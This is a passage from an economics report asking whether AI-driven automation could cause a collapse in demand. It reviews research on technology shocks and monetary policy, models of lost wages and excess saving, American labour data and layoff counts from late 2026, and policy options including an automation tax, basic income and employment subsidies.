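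Income moved from workers to owners for decades without a collapse in demand, which is evidence against any theory in which a lower labour share alone causes one. However, interest rates in rich countries fell by several percentage points between the 1980s and the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of the fall came from inequality, ageing populations or other causes. If the shift in income caused part of the fall, demand held up partly because borrowing became cheaper, which can't continue once rates can fall no further. Another caveat is that Autor and Salomons measured automation by changes in productivity, which include improvements that replace no workers.

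### Do people work less when productivity jumps?

Other research uses quarterly or annual data for the whole economy. *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (Galí, 1999) separates new technology from everything else that affects productivity by assuming that only technology changes output per hour permanently. Under this assumption, a tax cut or a banking crisis may change output per hour, but only temporarily. Galí isolated the permanent changes and found that hours of work fell after technology improved.

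This surprised economists who thought that technology drives booms. In their models, people work and invest more as soon as they become more productive. But suppose 100 people produce everything customers want to buy, and each becomes 2% more productive. If prices are slow to fall and spending stays the same, firms need only about 98 of them.

Basu, Fernald and Kimball reached the same conclusion by a different method in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (working paper 2004, final version 2006). Ordinary measures of productivity rise in a boom partly because firms work people and machines harder. Basu and colleagues estimated this extra effort in each industry from changes in the length of the working week, and removed it. They treated what remained as technology and tracked what happened after it improved, using American data from 1949 to 1996.

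| | Year of the improvement | One to two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Fall sharply | Recover |
| Output | Changes little | Rises strongly |
| Business investment | Falls sharply | Rises strongly |
| Spending on housing and durable goods | Rises | Rises further |
| Other consumption | Rises slightly, within the margin of error | Rises |

The bottom two rows matter for the theory of lost demand. Consumption did not fall along with hours, as it should have if workers had lost their jobs and then cut their spending. Firms cut hours because they could meet existing orders with fewer people, and they invested less because they also needed less equipment. In these data, spending rises too slowly to use the new capacity, as the Commission's arithmetic implies, but there is no sign of a downward spiral.

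*The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock*, by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson, used an earlier version of the same technology series and found that hours rise. Much of the dispute is over whether to study the level of hours worked per person or the change from one period to the next. Galí's method finds that hours fall after an improvement when it is applied to changes, but rise when it is applied to levels.

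Fernald, in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements*, traces the conflict to slow trends. Productivity growth and hours per person were both higher before 1973 than in the years after. Using levels can make this coincidence look like an effect of technology on hours. When Fernald allowed for breaks in the productivity trend, hours fell sharply in both versions. This makes the short-run fall the more convincing result for this period, though the sensitivity of the results to such choices is a reason for caution.

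Economists also disagree about the cause. In a published comment on *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, Yi Wen argued that a standard model with flexible prices can produce the same fall in hours, for example because people who feel richer may choose to work less. The best evidence that slow price changes are the cause comes from Italy. Basu and colleagues report that Marchetti and Nucci found that better technology reduced the use of labour and other inputs only at firms that seldom changed their prices.

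### Why the result depends on the central bank

A rise in productivity lowers costs and so tends to lower inflation. Suppose inflation drops from 4% to 3%, and the central bank cuts its interest rate from 5% to 4.5%. The real rate rises from 1% to 1.5% despite the cut, which holds back spending when the economy can produce more.

Galí, López-Salido and Vallés (2002), in *Technology Shocks and Monetary Policy*, found this pattern in the United States between 1954 and 1979. When technology improved, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by less than inflation fell. Hours worked dropped sharply and took more than two years to recover, and output rose above its starting level only after five quarters.

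The second period studied runs from 1982 to 1998, when Paul Volcker and later Alan Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve and kept inflation steadier. In those years, an improvement in technology raised output almost immediately and hardly changed hours worked. The comparison leaves out 1979 to 1982, when the Federal Reserve was using unusual methods to bring inflation down.

In the model, a 1% rise in productivity reduces employment by more than half a percent if the central bank holds the money supply fixed. Under the best policy, employment doesn't change.

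Basu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their longer period, concluding that American monetary policy did not respond enough to new technology. In a blog post, Kimball called the result an indictment of past policy. Christiano, Eichenbaum and co-authors instead find that hours rise, and they attribute this to the Federal Reserve accommodating the improvement in technology. Economists on both sides thus think the central bank's response helped determine what happened to hours.

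More recent work suggests that policy is only part of the explanation. Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2024) also find that hours behaved differently before and after the 1980s, and attribute this both to monetary policy and to how firms build up intangible capital, such as software and know-how. *Why Hours Worked Decline Less after Technology Shocks?* (2025) finds that the fall in hours gradually disappeared in rich countries, and examines how evenly technology improves across the economy as a possible explanation.

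*AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy* (Evgenidis and Fasianos, 2025) studies Britain, using about 550,000 patent documents to measure AI innovation between 1982 and 2022. Unexpected increases in AI innovation raised output, investment, wages and hours, and lowered unemployment. But patents give early news of a technology, so firms may invest and hire long before it replaces any workers. Most of the period also came before AI systems that could do a wide range of office work.

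These studies cover ordinary, mostly small improvements in technology. The American data that Basu, Galí and their colleagues used also end before the Federal Reserve's rate reached its floor in 2008. Their studies show that a central bank can prevent a temporary fall in hours when it has room to cut rates, but don't test what happens when it doesn't. The telephone cities during the Depression come closer to such a test, and employment fell in the worst-hit ones.

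### The argument from history

In a May 2026 essay, David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed fears of mass unemployment from AI as a "complete fantasy" (covered in Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*). He blamed these fears on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. His examples include American farming, which shed about a third of national employment while its output nearly tripled, and the spreadsheet, after which the country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

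Lichtenberg notes that the firm has invested billions in AI, which gives it an interest in the argument but doesn't make the argument wrong. History supports George about the long run. No earlier wave of automation left a country permanently short of work, and none clearly caused a national collapse in spending by itself.

But theories of lost demand require only that spending fall short of what the economy can produce for a time, not that the amount of work be fixed. The American data for 1954 to 1979 fit that condition. Some people can also be permanently worse off even when the totals recover. George's figures don't show how many of the million bookkeepers became analysts, and many telephone operators never returned to work that paid as well.

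Agriculture's share of American employment fell slowly, by 33 percentage points over about sixty years, or roughly half a point a year. At that pace, much of the adjustment could happen between generations, as farmers retired and their children took other jobs.

Spending also recovered in a different way each time. Cheaper cloth and foreign customers supported the cotton mills, and railway investment supported the wider British economy in the 1840s. In the telephone cities, prices rose and new kinds of office work restored spending. In the 1960s, tax cuts and military spending restored it. This variety is encouraging because it means an economy has several ways to replace lost demand. It also means that recovery was never automatic and depended on conditions that may be absent next time.

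All of these waves left most work untouched. *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Liu and Papanikolaou's (2025) study of two centuries of patents, reports that 88% of patents in 1850 concerned manual tasks. By 2010 the figure was about 60%, while the share for cognitive tasks had risen from 8% to 36%. People who lost manual work could move into offices, schools and hospitals partly because machines were not yet much use there. Liu and Papanikolaou add that systematic evidence on technology and the demand for labour over such long periods is still limited.

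If nearly all work were automated at once, displaced workers would no longer have those other places and occupations to turn to. When automation eliminates 2% of jobs, the other 98% of workers still earn and spend, and there are about 49 employed people for every job seeker. If automation eliminated half of all jobs within a few years, there would be only one employed person for every job seeker. Multiplying the robot estimates by a few hundred would not reliably predict the effects, because the estimates come from a country where most places and occupations were still hiring.

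## Whether transformative AI could make demand collapse

Transformative AI would be able to do most of today's paid work, which could leave displaced workers with few other jobs. Wages might then shrink to a small part of national income and stay there. The owners of the machines would have to buy most of what the machines made, or it would go unsold.

The Citrini memo tells a story in which transformative AI makes demand collapse. Imas modeled that story to find the conditions under which output would shrink, and concluded that they are possible but probably too extreme to occur together.

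### An island with idle nets

Imas begins with an island where 10 owners provide nets and ladders, and 100 workers use them to catch fish and pick coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When somebody invents nets that work by themselves, the workers all move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper and output rises. Then machines replace the workers in the groves too, leaving them with no other jobs and nothing to spend. The machines could supply 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200.

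Economists call the owners satiated, meaning they have all they want. Leaving the machines idle is wasteful because they could feed every worker with almost no loss to the owners.

But an owner with idle nets would lose almost nothing by selling one more fish cheaply, so competition should push prices down until people with very little income could eat. Imas answers that goods will always cost something because machines need scarce energy, land and materials. However, an island that uses 2% of its capacity would have plenty of all three to spare. Demand would therefore collapse only if something held prices up, such as a monopoly or slow price adjustment.

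### From 100 to 52

In Imas's full model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Households also have some baseline spending that doesn't depend on their income. Nobody invests, and firms produce only what households buy, so

output = baseline spending / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

The average weights workers and owners by their shares of national income.

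| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Average spending from an extra dollar | 62 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Baseline spending | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

In this example, AI lowers prices by 30%, but households already have nearly all they want, so they raise their baseline purchases only from 38 to 40.

The shift in income reduces output more than satiation does. If households had kept spending the same amount of money on baseline goods as prices fell, they would have bought 54 instead of 40, but output would still have dropped to 71.

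Baseline spending would have to rise to 76.5, about twice its old level, to keep output at 100. The table shows how far the labour share can fall before output falls, for different levels of baseline spending after AI.

| Baseline spending after AI | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 76.5 | 5% |
| 80 or more | Output never falls |

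Imas is reassured by the idea that the labour share would have to collapse before output shrinks. That is true only if cheaper goods lead people to buy much more. Otherwise, starting from the 40 percent labour share in Imas's example, a fall of three percentage points is enough to shrink output.

This sensitivity is a reason to distrust the simple model, which implies that a fall in the labour share from 60% to 50% would reduce output by 11%. That is about three times what Onaran and Galanis's estimate for the world economy suggests.

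Workers may also be unable to pay for their share of the baseline spending. Suppose that before AI, workers and owners each spent exactly what they earned. Workers' baseline spending was then 6 and owners' was 32. After AI, workers earn less than 3 but spend almost 9, so they have to cover the difference by borrowing or drawing on savings. If they could do neither, output would settle at about 44.

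### Savings in search of a borrower

Owners who don't consume their income could invest it, so Imas adds investment to the model. Before AI, firms have machines and buildings worth 300 and invest 15 a year, just enough to replace what wears out. Baseline spending must be 23 for the total to reach 100.

After AI, consumption would be so low that firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep the economy at full output. Interest rates would normally fall until firms wanted to borrow that much, but the floor on rates can prevent this. If firms kept investing 15% of output, output would drop to about 37 and the stock of machines would shrink too. Doubling the investment share to 30% would raise output only to about 49.

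The same figures can support the opposite forecast, in which savings pay for an investment boom instead of causing a slump. Before AI, owners earn 40 a year on capital worth 300, or 13%. If output held at 100, they would earn 95, or 32%. A return that high would normally start a rush to build machines. Keeping output at 100 would take investment of about 53 a year. Of that, 15 would replace worn-out capital, and the rest would expand the capital stock by about 13% a year. Few large economies have ever grown that fast.

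Whether demand could collapse depends heavily on which assets the owners hold. High profits on machines create demand by encouraging people to build more of them, whereas high rents on land mainly raise its price, because nobody can make more land. Firms also need to expect customers for what the new machines produce before they build them, and those customers can be other firms that are building machines only while the boom continues.

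### When the shortage is of savers

Low wages can also shrink an economy that sells everything it makes. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues use a model to show that smart machines could leave people unable to buy what the machines produce. Unlike Imas's island, the economy in their model runs short of capital rather than customers.

The model has two products, which Benzell and colleagues call corn and prayers. Machines and software make corn, and people provide prayers, a personal service. People work when young, save part of their pay and live on their savings when old. The savings of the young pay for the economy's machines.

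Suppose software starts to last longer. Programmers are in demand at first, because their work keeps its value. Wages and saving rise, and the economy booms. But old software accumulates and competes with the people who write new software. Programmers then move into personal services and push down pay there too. Young people on lower wages save less, so the next generation has fewer machines and produces less.

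Imas reports a simulation in which the saving rate is 20% and most software begins to last from one generation to the next. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. With a saving rate of 85%, people are permanently better off.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, call a similar result a paradox of robotic productivity, because better robots can lower output a generation later, including the robots' own output. In an earlier version of the argument, *Robots* (2015), they found that in some cases small improvements in robots make future generations poorer while large ones make them richer.

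The two theories call for opposite remedies. On Imas's island, output rises if income goes to people who will spend it, whereas in *Robots Are Us* it rises in the long run if income goes to people who will save it. In the second case, a programme that took money from savers to support consumption would worsen the shortage of capital. Sachs and his co-authors recommend redistribution between generations, so that the older people who gain from the machines leave more to the young.

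The theories also make opposite assumptions about the people who receive the income from machines. Imas assumes that they save too much of it, while the other model assumes that they are retired and spend what they have. The evidence that rich households save a large part of their income favours Imas's assumption.

Interest rates offer a way to tell the two problems apart, because too much saving pushes rates down towards the floor, while too little capital raises the return on each machine and so pushes rates up. The slow version also leaves more time to respond, because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years.

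### The threshold for a spiral

Chen's March 2026 model gives a condition under which lost sales and further automation would feed each other. The paper's December revision, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), dropped the model and took up a different question, but the model remains one of the few attempts to identify such a condition.

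The labour share falls towards zero if AI's capability grows faster than a threshold rate. New kinds of work for people raise the threshold, and a wider gap between what workers and owners spend lowers it.

Chen simulates capability growth of 5%, 20% and 40% a year. At 5%, the labour share declines slowly. If the government does nothing, consumption falls over ten years by 5% to 12% at 20% growth, and by 15% to 30% at 40% growth. For comparison, American consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different settings. The typical run ended well, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the range of settings Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

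The threshold is difficult to apply because capability has no agreed unit. Chen takes the growth rates partly from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Capability has more than doubled every year by that measure, far faster than in Chen's extreme case, and no spiral has started. Capability has grown much more slowly when measured by its effect on costs across the economy.

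The assumption about spending also exaggerates the danger. Chen's equation requires the two groups' marginal propensities to consume to add up to one, so if workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar, owners can spend only 15. At the starting labour share of 56%, this puts consumption at 54% of output, but the actual figure is 68%. Chen accepts that owners probably spend 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, consumption rises to 63% of output, closer to the actual figure, and the difference between the groups narrows from 70 cents to 50. This smaller difference weakens the feedback and raises the threshold.

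Chen's measure of how fast money circulates includes consumption and government transfers but leaves out investment. A dollar an owner spends on a data centre therefore counts as withdrawn from the economy, even though builders and engineers receive it.

Debt is the most plausible part of the spiral. Chen estimates that a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. That chance rises to 18% if the borrower's income drops by 20%, and to 40% if it drops by 30%. Many well-paid office workers with large mortgages are in the richest fifth of American households, which accounts for roughly half to two thirds of consumption. But Chen points out that defaults become a national problem only if many borrowers lose income together, the losses last, and lenders refuse to renegotiate.

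### What could hold demand up

Investment in AI is itself a large source of demand. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that six of the biggest AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to it in 2025. In the third quarter of that year, the largest American technology firms for the first time invested more than their operations brought in, and they raised over $100 billion in new debt. A demand collapse requires the winners from AI to save money that nobody invests, but these companies were borrowing and investing.

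In EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens estimates how much AI investment added to US growth. He counts spending on data centres, power, computers, software and research. These categories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth from 2007 to 2019. In the first half of 2025, they added 0.76 points, and he attributes the extra 0.35 points or so to AI. The effect on American output was smaller, because perhaps a third or more of the equipment came from abroad.

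Together, these categories make up only 7.7% of US output. In Imas's example, total investment has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. AI investment can easily make up for a modest fall in wages, but if wages fell to 5% of national income, it would have to grow to several times the size of all technology spending today and stay there.

Owners' consumption could fill part of the gap. In Imas's version without investment, output would stay at 100 if owners spent 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20 cents. Imas doubts that spending would stay at 20 cents permanently, because people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games. With AI, these might include longer lives or virtual worlds.

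Imas uses lighting to illustrate satiation, but the example supports both views. Light cost about 40,000 times as much in 1800 as in the 1990s, and nobody now buys 40,000 times as much of it. A reader commented under the essay that people use about 13,000 times as much. Spending on light still fell, but the money went to other goods. In the model, demand collapses only if people have had enough of everything at once.

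New wants help only if satisfying them takes new production, as a spacecraft does but an existing beach house or an old painting doesn't.

Governments can also move income to people who will spend it. In Imas's example without investment, transfers from owners to workers would have to reach about 52% of output to bring output back to 100. That is far larger than any existing welfare programme, but much of the money returns to the owners. Each dollar they transfer raises output by 92 cents, of which they receive 87 cents as income. Their net cost is therefore 13 cents per dollar, which satiated owners would barely miss.

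For that reason Imas expects governments to act before growth turns negative, through more social insurance, shorter working weeks or publicly owned investment funds. Imas also expects the change to be gradual, since people will keep an advantage for a time in work that needs physical presence, personal trust or a legally responsible human. Slow change helps mainly by giving governments and investors time to respond, since on Imas's numbers it doesn't reduce the spending they eventually have to replace.

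### Poor workers in a rich economy

Even if output never fell, a labour share of 5% would be a disaster for most workers. The table shows what workers and owners would earn at different levels of output. Before AI, workers earned 60 and owners 40.

| Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (demand collapses) | 2.6 | 50 |
| 100 (demand holds up) | 5 | 95 |
| 200 (the economy doubles) | 10 | 190 |
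| 1,200 | 60 | 1,140 |

In the collapse, workers lose 57.4 of their 60 in income. If demand holds up, they still lose 55. The shortage of demand therefore accounts for only about 4% of their loss, and the shift in income for the rest. Even if the economy doubled in size, they would be 83% poorer than when they started. Output would have to grow twelvefold to restore their original income, which would take 26 years at 10% growth a year.

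In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the same technology causes a slump or a boom depending on the central bank's policy. The model has a similar implication at these extremes. A central bank that prevented the slump would save the economy 48 units of output, and workers would receive 2.4 of them.

Much of the public debate treats a collapse in demand and a collapse in wages as the same thing. Critics of the Citrini memo gave good reasons to expect that somebody would buy what AI produces, but those reasons don't show that workers could. People who fear a collapse in demand are often describing a loss of wages, which would be just as serious even if owners bought everything the machines made. For this reason, Imas warns against using GDP figures to judge AI's effects on welfare.

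The efficiency argument for intervention applies to a slump in demand. If the economy booms but wages are tiny, the case for helping workers rests on fairness or on their inability to insure against lost wages.

### The figures for late 2026

The American unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November. It fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

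Hiring this weak could mean that employers lack customers or that they lack applicants. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics took the second view, calling the economy "at or very near full employment".

The labour force is shrinking, and some of the people leaving it may have lost work to AI and given up looking, which the unemployment rate would not show. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million. If all of the million people who left the labour force had done so for that reason and were counted as unemployed, the rate would be a little over 4.5%, still low by historical standards.

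Prices and interest rates are clearer evidence about total demand. Consumer prices had risen by 3.7% over the year, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. If demand were too weak, inflation would normally be falling and the central bank would be looking to cut rates. The figures don't fit *Robots Are Us* much better. A shortage of capital would cause high interest rates, but in late 2026 high rates accompanied a boom in investment.

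Some details could be early signs of weaker household spending. Hourly pay had risen by 3.0% over the year, less than prices, so an hour's work bought about 0.7% less than a year before. Restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs in November, and shops cut 6,000. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, partly because of AI investment, and construction firms added 8,000. A shift in spending from households to data centres would produce this pattern, but so would higher energy prices, and a single month's figures for one industry are often misleading.

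The available evidence on the labour share through 2025 does not support the idea that AI was shifting income to owners. In EPI's figures for American companies outside finance, profits' share of income rose about five percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, as businesses used post-pandemic shortages to raise prices. Workers regained two of those points in 2024 and 2025, while firms were adopting AI quickly. Bivens thinks forces other than AI explain both changes.

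### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off people find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first eleven months of the year they named it for 142,393 cuts, or 21%, which was 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023.

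But over the same eleven months, announced job cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI's share rose partly because employers announced far fewer cuts of other kinds, especially in government.

The insurance industry, which employed the clerk, announced 5,711 job cuts in November, its highest monthly total on record. The previous record was set in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate gave AI as one of the reasons for its cuts.

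The count records what employers announce, which can differ from what they do and why. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising, while one that is replacing people with AI may prefer to keep quiet. Employers that use AI instead of replacing retirees, or that hire fewer graduates, announce no cuts. Announced cuts can also be spread over several years. In November, Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company based in Ohio, said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month and Ohio employers announced 15,790, so this one long-term plan probably explains much of the jump in AI-related cuts from 1,265 in October.

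Even taken at face value, the reported job cuts are too few to affect national demand much. Suppose AI caused all 214,218 cuts attributed to it since 2023, each worker had earned $80,000 a year, none had found other income, and they cut their spending by 80 cents for each dollar lost. Household spending would be about $14 billion a year lower, or 0.05% of US output. Bivens estimates that AI investment added about seven times that share to growth in early 2025.

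Studies of employment are less conclusive. Many compare occupations more and less exposed to AI and find no clear difference in jobs. Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect such studies could miss. If all the working time that people report saving with AI had turned into lower employment, the effect on their scale would be 0.36. Their re-estimate of one prominent comparison is consistent with any effect up to 0.39, so it can't rule out even that case. Like comparisons between towns, these studies also miss any loss that everyone shares, such as a general fall in demand.

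No demand loss from AI was therefore visible in the national figures at the end of 2026, though the boom in AI investment could be hiding one, and there could be losses in particular occupations or towns. The boom is also a more immediate risk to spending than automation is. Bivens calculates that if American share prices fell by a quarter, to a more normal level relative to profits, households would lose about $10 trillion in wealth and cut their spending by around $200 billion a year. That is about fifteen times the largest loss of spending that the announced AI layoffs would cause on the assumptions above.

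## Which policy corrects which failure

Economists comparing policies start from the targeting principle, which is that a remedy should act on the decision that goes wrong. If speeding causes accidents, a fine for speeding does more good than a tax on cars, which careful drivers also pay. Automation can involve several failures, and the table pairs each with the policy that acts on it most directly.

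| Failure | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|
| Too little total spending | Lower interest rates or, at the floor, public spending and transfers |
| Wages above the opportunity cost of labour | Employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour |
| Displaced workers who can't borrow | Public loans, unemployment insurance or wage insurance |
| Excess automation that remains | A tax on automation |

If the café lacks customers because the whole country is spending too little, a lower interest rate or a public transfer can bring them back, whether automation or a housing crash caused the drop in spending. A tax on software would help only by keeping the clerk in her old job, and the country would give up whatever the software saves.

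A public loan at 5% solves the problem for the clerk who would repay $1,300 next year to have $1,000 today, because she would repay only $1,050. Banks hesitate to lend to her because they have little to seize if she doesn't repay, but a tax office can collect from her later earnings. Insurance also helps. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Wage insurance pays part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one, so people receive it only once they are working again.

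Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue for an automation tax using a related principle from the economist Jan Tinbergen, that each separate failure needs its own policy instrument. The same principle is also a reason not to use the tax for problems that loans or interest rates can solve, since a tax high enough to make up for missing credit would also slow automation in occupations where people have savings.

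### How large an automation tax should be

A firm in the layoff model automates until the saving on the next task, s, no longer covers the integration cost kα plus the firm's own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N. A tax of τ on each automated task reduces the saving to s − τ, so firms stop at

α = (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k

Their joint profit is highest at (s − ℓ)/k. The two rates are equal when

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

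The tax equals the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. In the seven-firm example, lost sales (ℓ) are 0.35 of a wage and six sevenths of that falls on rivals, so the tax is 0.30 of a wage. It reduces automation from 65% to 35%.

That tax serves the firms' owners. If buyers, owners and workers count equally, the best automation rate is (ηw − c)/k. Firms choose that rate when the tax is

τ = (1 − η)w − ℓ/N

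This report derives the formula by applying the wider benchmark to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model; their paper does not give it. In the example, the formula gives 0.70 − 0.05, or 0.65 of a wage, which stops automation altogether. The 0.70 is the output that displaced workers no longer produce. The 0.05 is a discount because each firm already limits its automation slightly to protect its own sales, even though buyers would gain what the firm would lose.

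For a job that pays $4,000 a month, the two taxes are $1,200 and $2,600 a month. The table gives the taxes as fractions of the wage under different assumptions.

| | Best for the firms jointly | Best when everyone counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-firm example | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Displaced workers recover 75% of their wages | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Displaced workers recover all of their wages | 0 | 0 |
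| Firms export everything they make | 0 | 0.70 |
| One firm instead of seven | 0 | 0.35 |
| Displaced workers value free time as highly as lost pay | 0.30 | −0.05 (a subsidy) |

A government therefore can't set the tax rate until it has decided which failure the tax is meant to correct. To correct for lost sales, it needs to know how many firms compete and where their workers shop, while for idle labour it mostly needs to know what displaced workers do next.

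The insurer that employs the clerk sells no lunches, so it loses no sales by replacing her. The second formula then gives a tax of $4,000 − $1,500, or $2,500 a month. The insurer saves $3,000 by replacing her, so it would still do so and keep $500 after the tax. That is the right result, because her layoff produces a net gain of $500. The tax would stop the insurer only if the software cost more than the $1,500 a month she can produce elsewhere.

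Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that even an imprecise tax removes much of the loss, because the loss rises with the square of the gap between actual automation and the joint optimum. In the example, a tax of 0.15, half the size that is best for the firms, removes three quarters of the owners' loss. But a tax of 0.60 would cut automation to 5%, as far below the joint optimum as the untaxed rate of 65% is above it, and the firms would earn no more than they do untaxed, even if they got all the revenue back. If every displaced worker found an equally good job and the government kept the tax at 0.30, the tax itself would waste 0.045 per task-position.

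The tax also creates a conflict over its revenue, which is 0.105 per task-position when the tax is 0.30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would like to spend it on retraining, which raises η and so lets the tax shrink over time. However, owners reach their best joint profit only if the government returns the money to them. If it keeps the money, each firm earns 0.044 less per task-position than it would with no automation, compared with 0.016 more in the untaxed market. Owners need about 57% of the revenue back to do as well as they would without the tax. The tax can benefit both workers and owners, but if most of the revenue goes to retraining, owners lose unless the retraining soon restores workers' spending.

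### The alternatives in the layoff model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the tax with five alternatives and conclude that none fully closes the gap. The table applies their formulas to the seven-firm example.

| Policy | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 25% tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
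| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Retraining raises recovered wages from 30% to 50% | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| Automation tax of 0.30 | 35% | 35% | 0 |

**Profits tax.** A firm that keeps 75 cents of each extra dollar of profit still gains by earning it, so a profits tax doesn't change how much the firm automates, provided it can deduct the full cost of automating immediately. If the firm paid the American corporate rate of 21% and could never deduct the cost of integrating AI, it would automate 51% of its tasks. If it could deduct the cost gradually, it would automate between 51% and 65%, the share under immediate deduction. Whether a profits tax slows automation therefore depends on the deduction rules.

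**Worker equity**, which gives workers a share of profits, returns some money to the sector, but very little of it reaches the firm that shares its profits. Workers spend 50 cents of each dollar they receive in the sector, and the firm gets a seventh of that, about 7 cents, so no firm would share profits voluntarily. Even if a law gave workers all the profits, firms would still automate 61% of their tasks.

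**Retraining**, if it works, is the most useful of the five policies on either benchmark. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that it is slower and harder to organise than sending people money. In their model, a benefit cheque and a new job both raise η and restore lost sales, but only the job restores lost production. Wage insurance that replaced all lost pay would close the gap in the table but could still leave people idle.

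**Bargaining.** A firm's own workers might negotiate severance pay, perhaps with AI agents bargaining for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that this narrows the gap without closing it, because the lost sales hurt the owners of rival firms, who take no part in the negotiation. They also expect any pact among the firms to break down.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's treatment of severance seems too harsh. If a law required firms to pay about 0.32 of a wage for each task they automate, they would automate 35% of tasks, as they do under the tax. The paper still finds a gap because it compares this choice with the 19% that firms would jointly prefer while paying the severance. The automation tax fails the same test, since firms that acted together and had to pay a tax of 0.30 would prefer to automate 5%. Compulsory severance is in effect an automation tax paid directly to the people who lose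 their jobs, although firms could avoid it by not replacing people who leave.

### Basic income below full employment

Basic income does not change how much firms automate in the model, because it adds a fixed sum to spending in the sector and each firm receives its share however much it automates. If the payment adds 0.20 per task-position to sales, profit rises by 0.20 at both 35% and 65% automation, so a firm that preferred 65% still does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that this result applies to the payment they model, not to every design of basic income. They add that higher profits could attract more firms and so widen the gap.

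Output in the model is fixed, so the extra spending can only raise prices. In an economy with idle cafés and waiters, it would also raise output. Take the slump in which automation moves $100 from workers, who spend 90 cents of each dollar, to owners, who spend 40 cents. Spending falls by $50, and with a multiplier of 2, output falls by $100. Suppose the government then taxes owners $100 and divides the money equally among all households, a tenth of whom are owners. Workers get $90 and spend $81 of it. Owners lose $90 on balance and spend $36 less. Spending rises by $45 and output by $90, which reverses nine tenths of the slump.

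The cafés then start hiring, displaced workers find jobs sooner, and η rises. If η rose from 30% to 50%, the gap would narrow from 30 points to 21, as with retraining. Basic income would then reduce over-automation after all, mainly by making more of the automation worthwhile. At full employment the effect disappears, because the central bank would have to raise interest rates to keep the extra spending from causing inflation.

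Basic income is still poorly targeted for this, since most of it goes to people who have kept their jobs. A benefit paid only to displaced workers would raise output slightly more for the same money and do far more for the people who need it.

### Employment subsidies and the tax bias against labour

Fornaro and Wolf favour an employment subsidy, in which the government pays part of every firm's wage bill. They would finance it with a lump-sum tax on owners of capital, which doesn't vary with what the owners do. The subsidy makes labour cheaper, which holds down prices in the early years, when automation tends to raise inflation. It also increases workers' income, which supports spending later, when interest rates may be at their floor.

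In their example, AI reduces workers' share of income from 60% to 57%. By their formula, a subsidy of 5% of wages would restore the share to 60%. It would cost 3% of output, or about $840 billion a year in a $28 trillion economy. Real governments also have no lump-sum tax on capitalists, and the taxes they do have might discourage investment.

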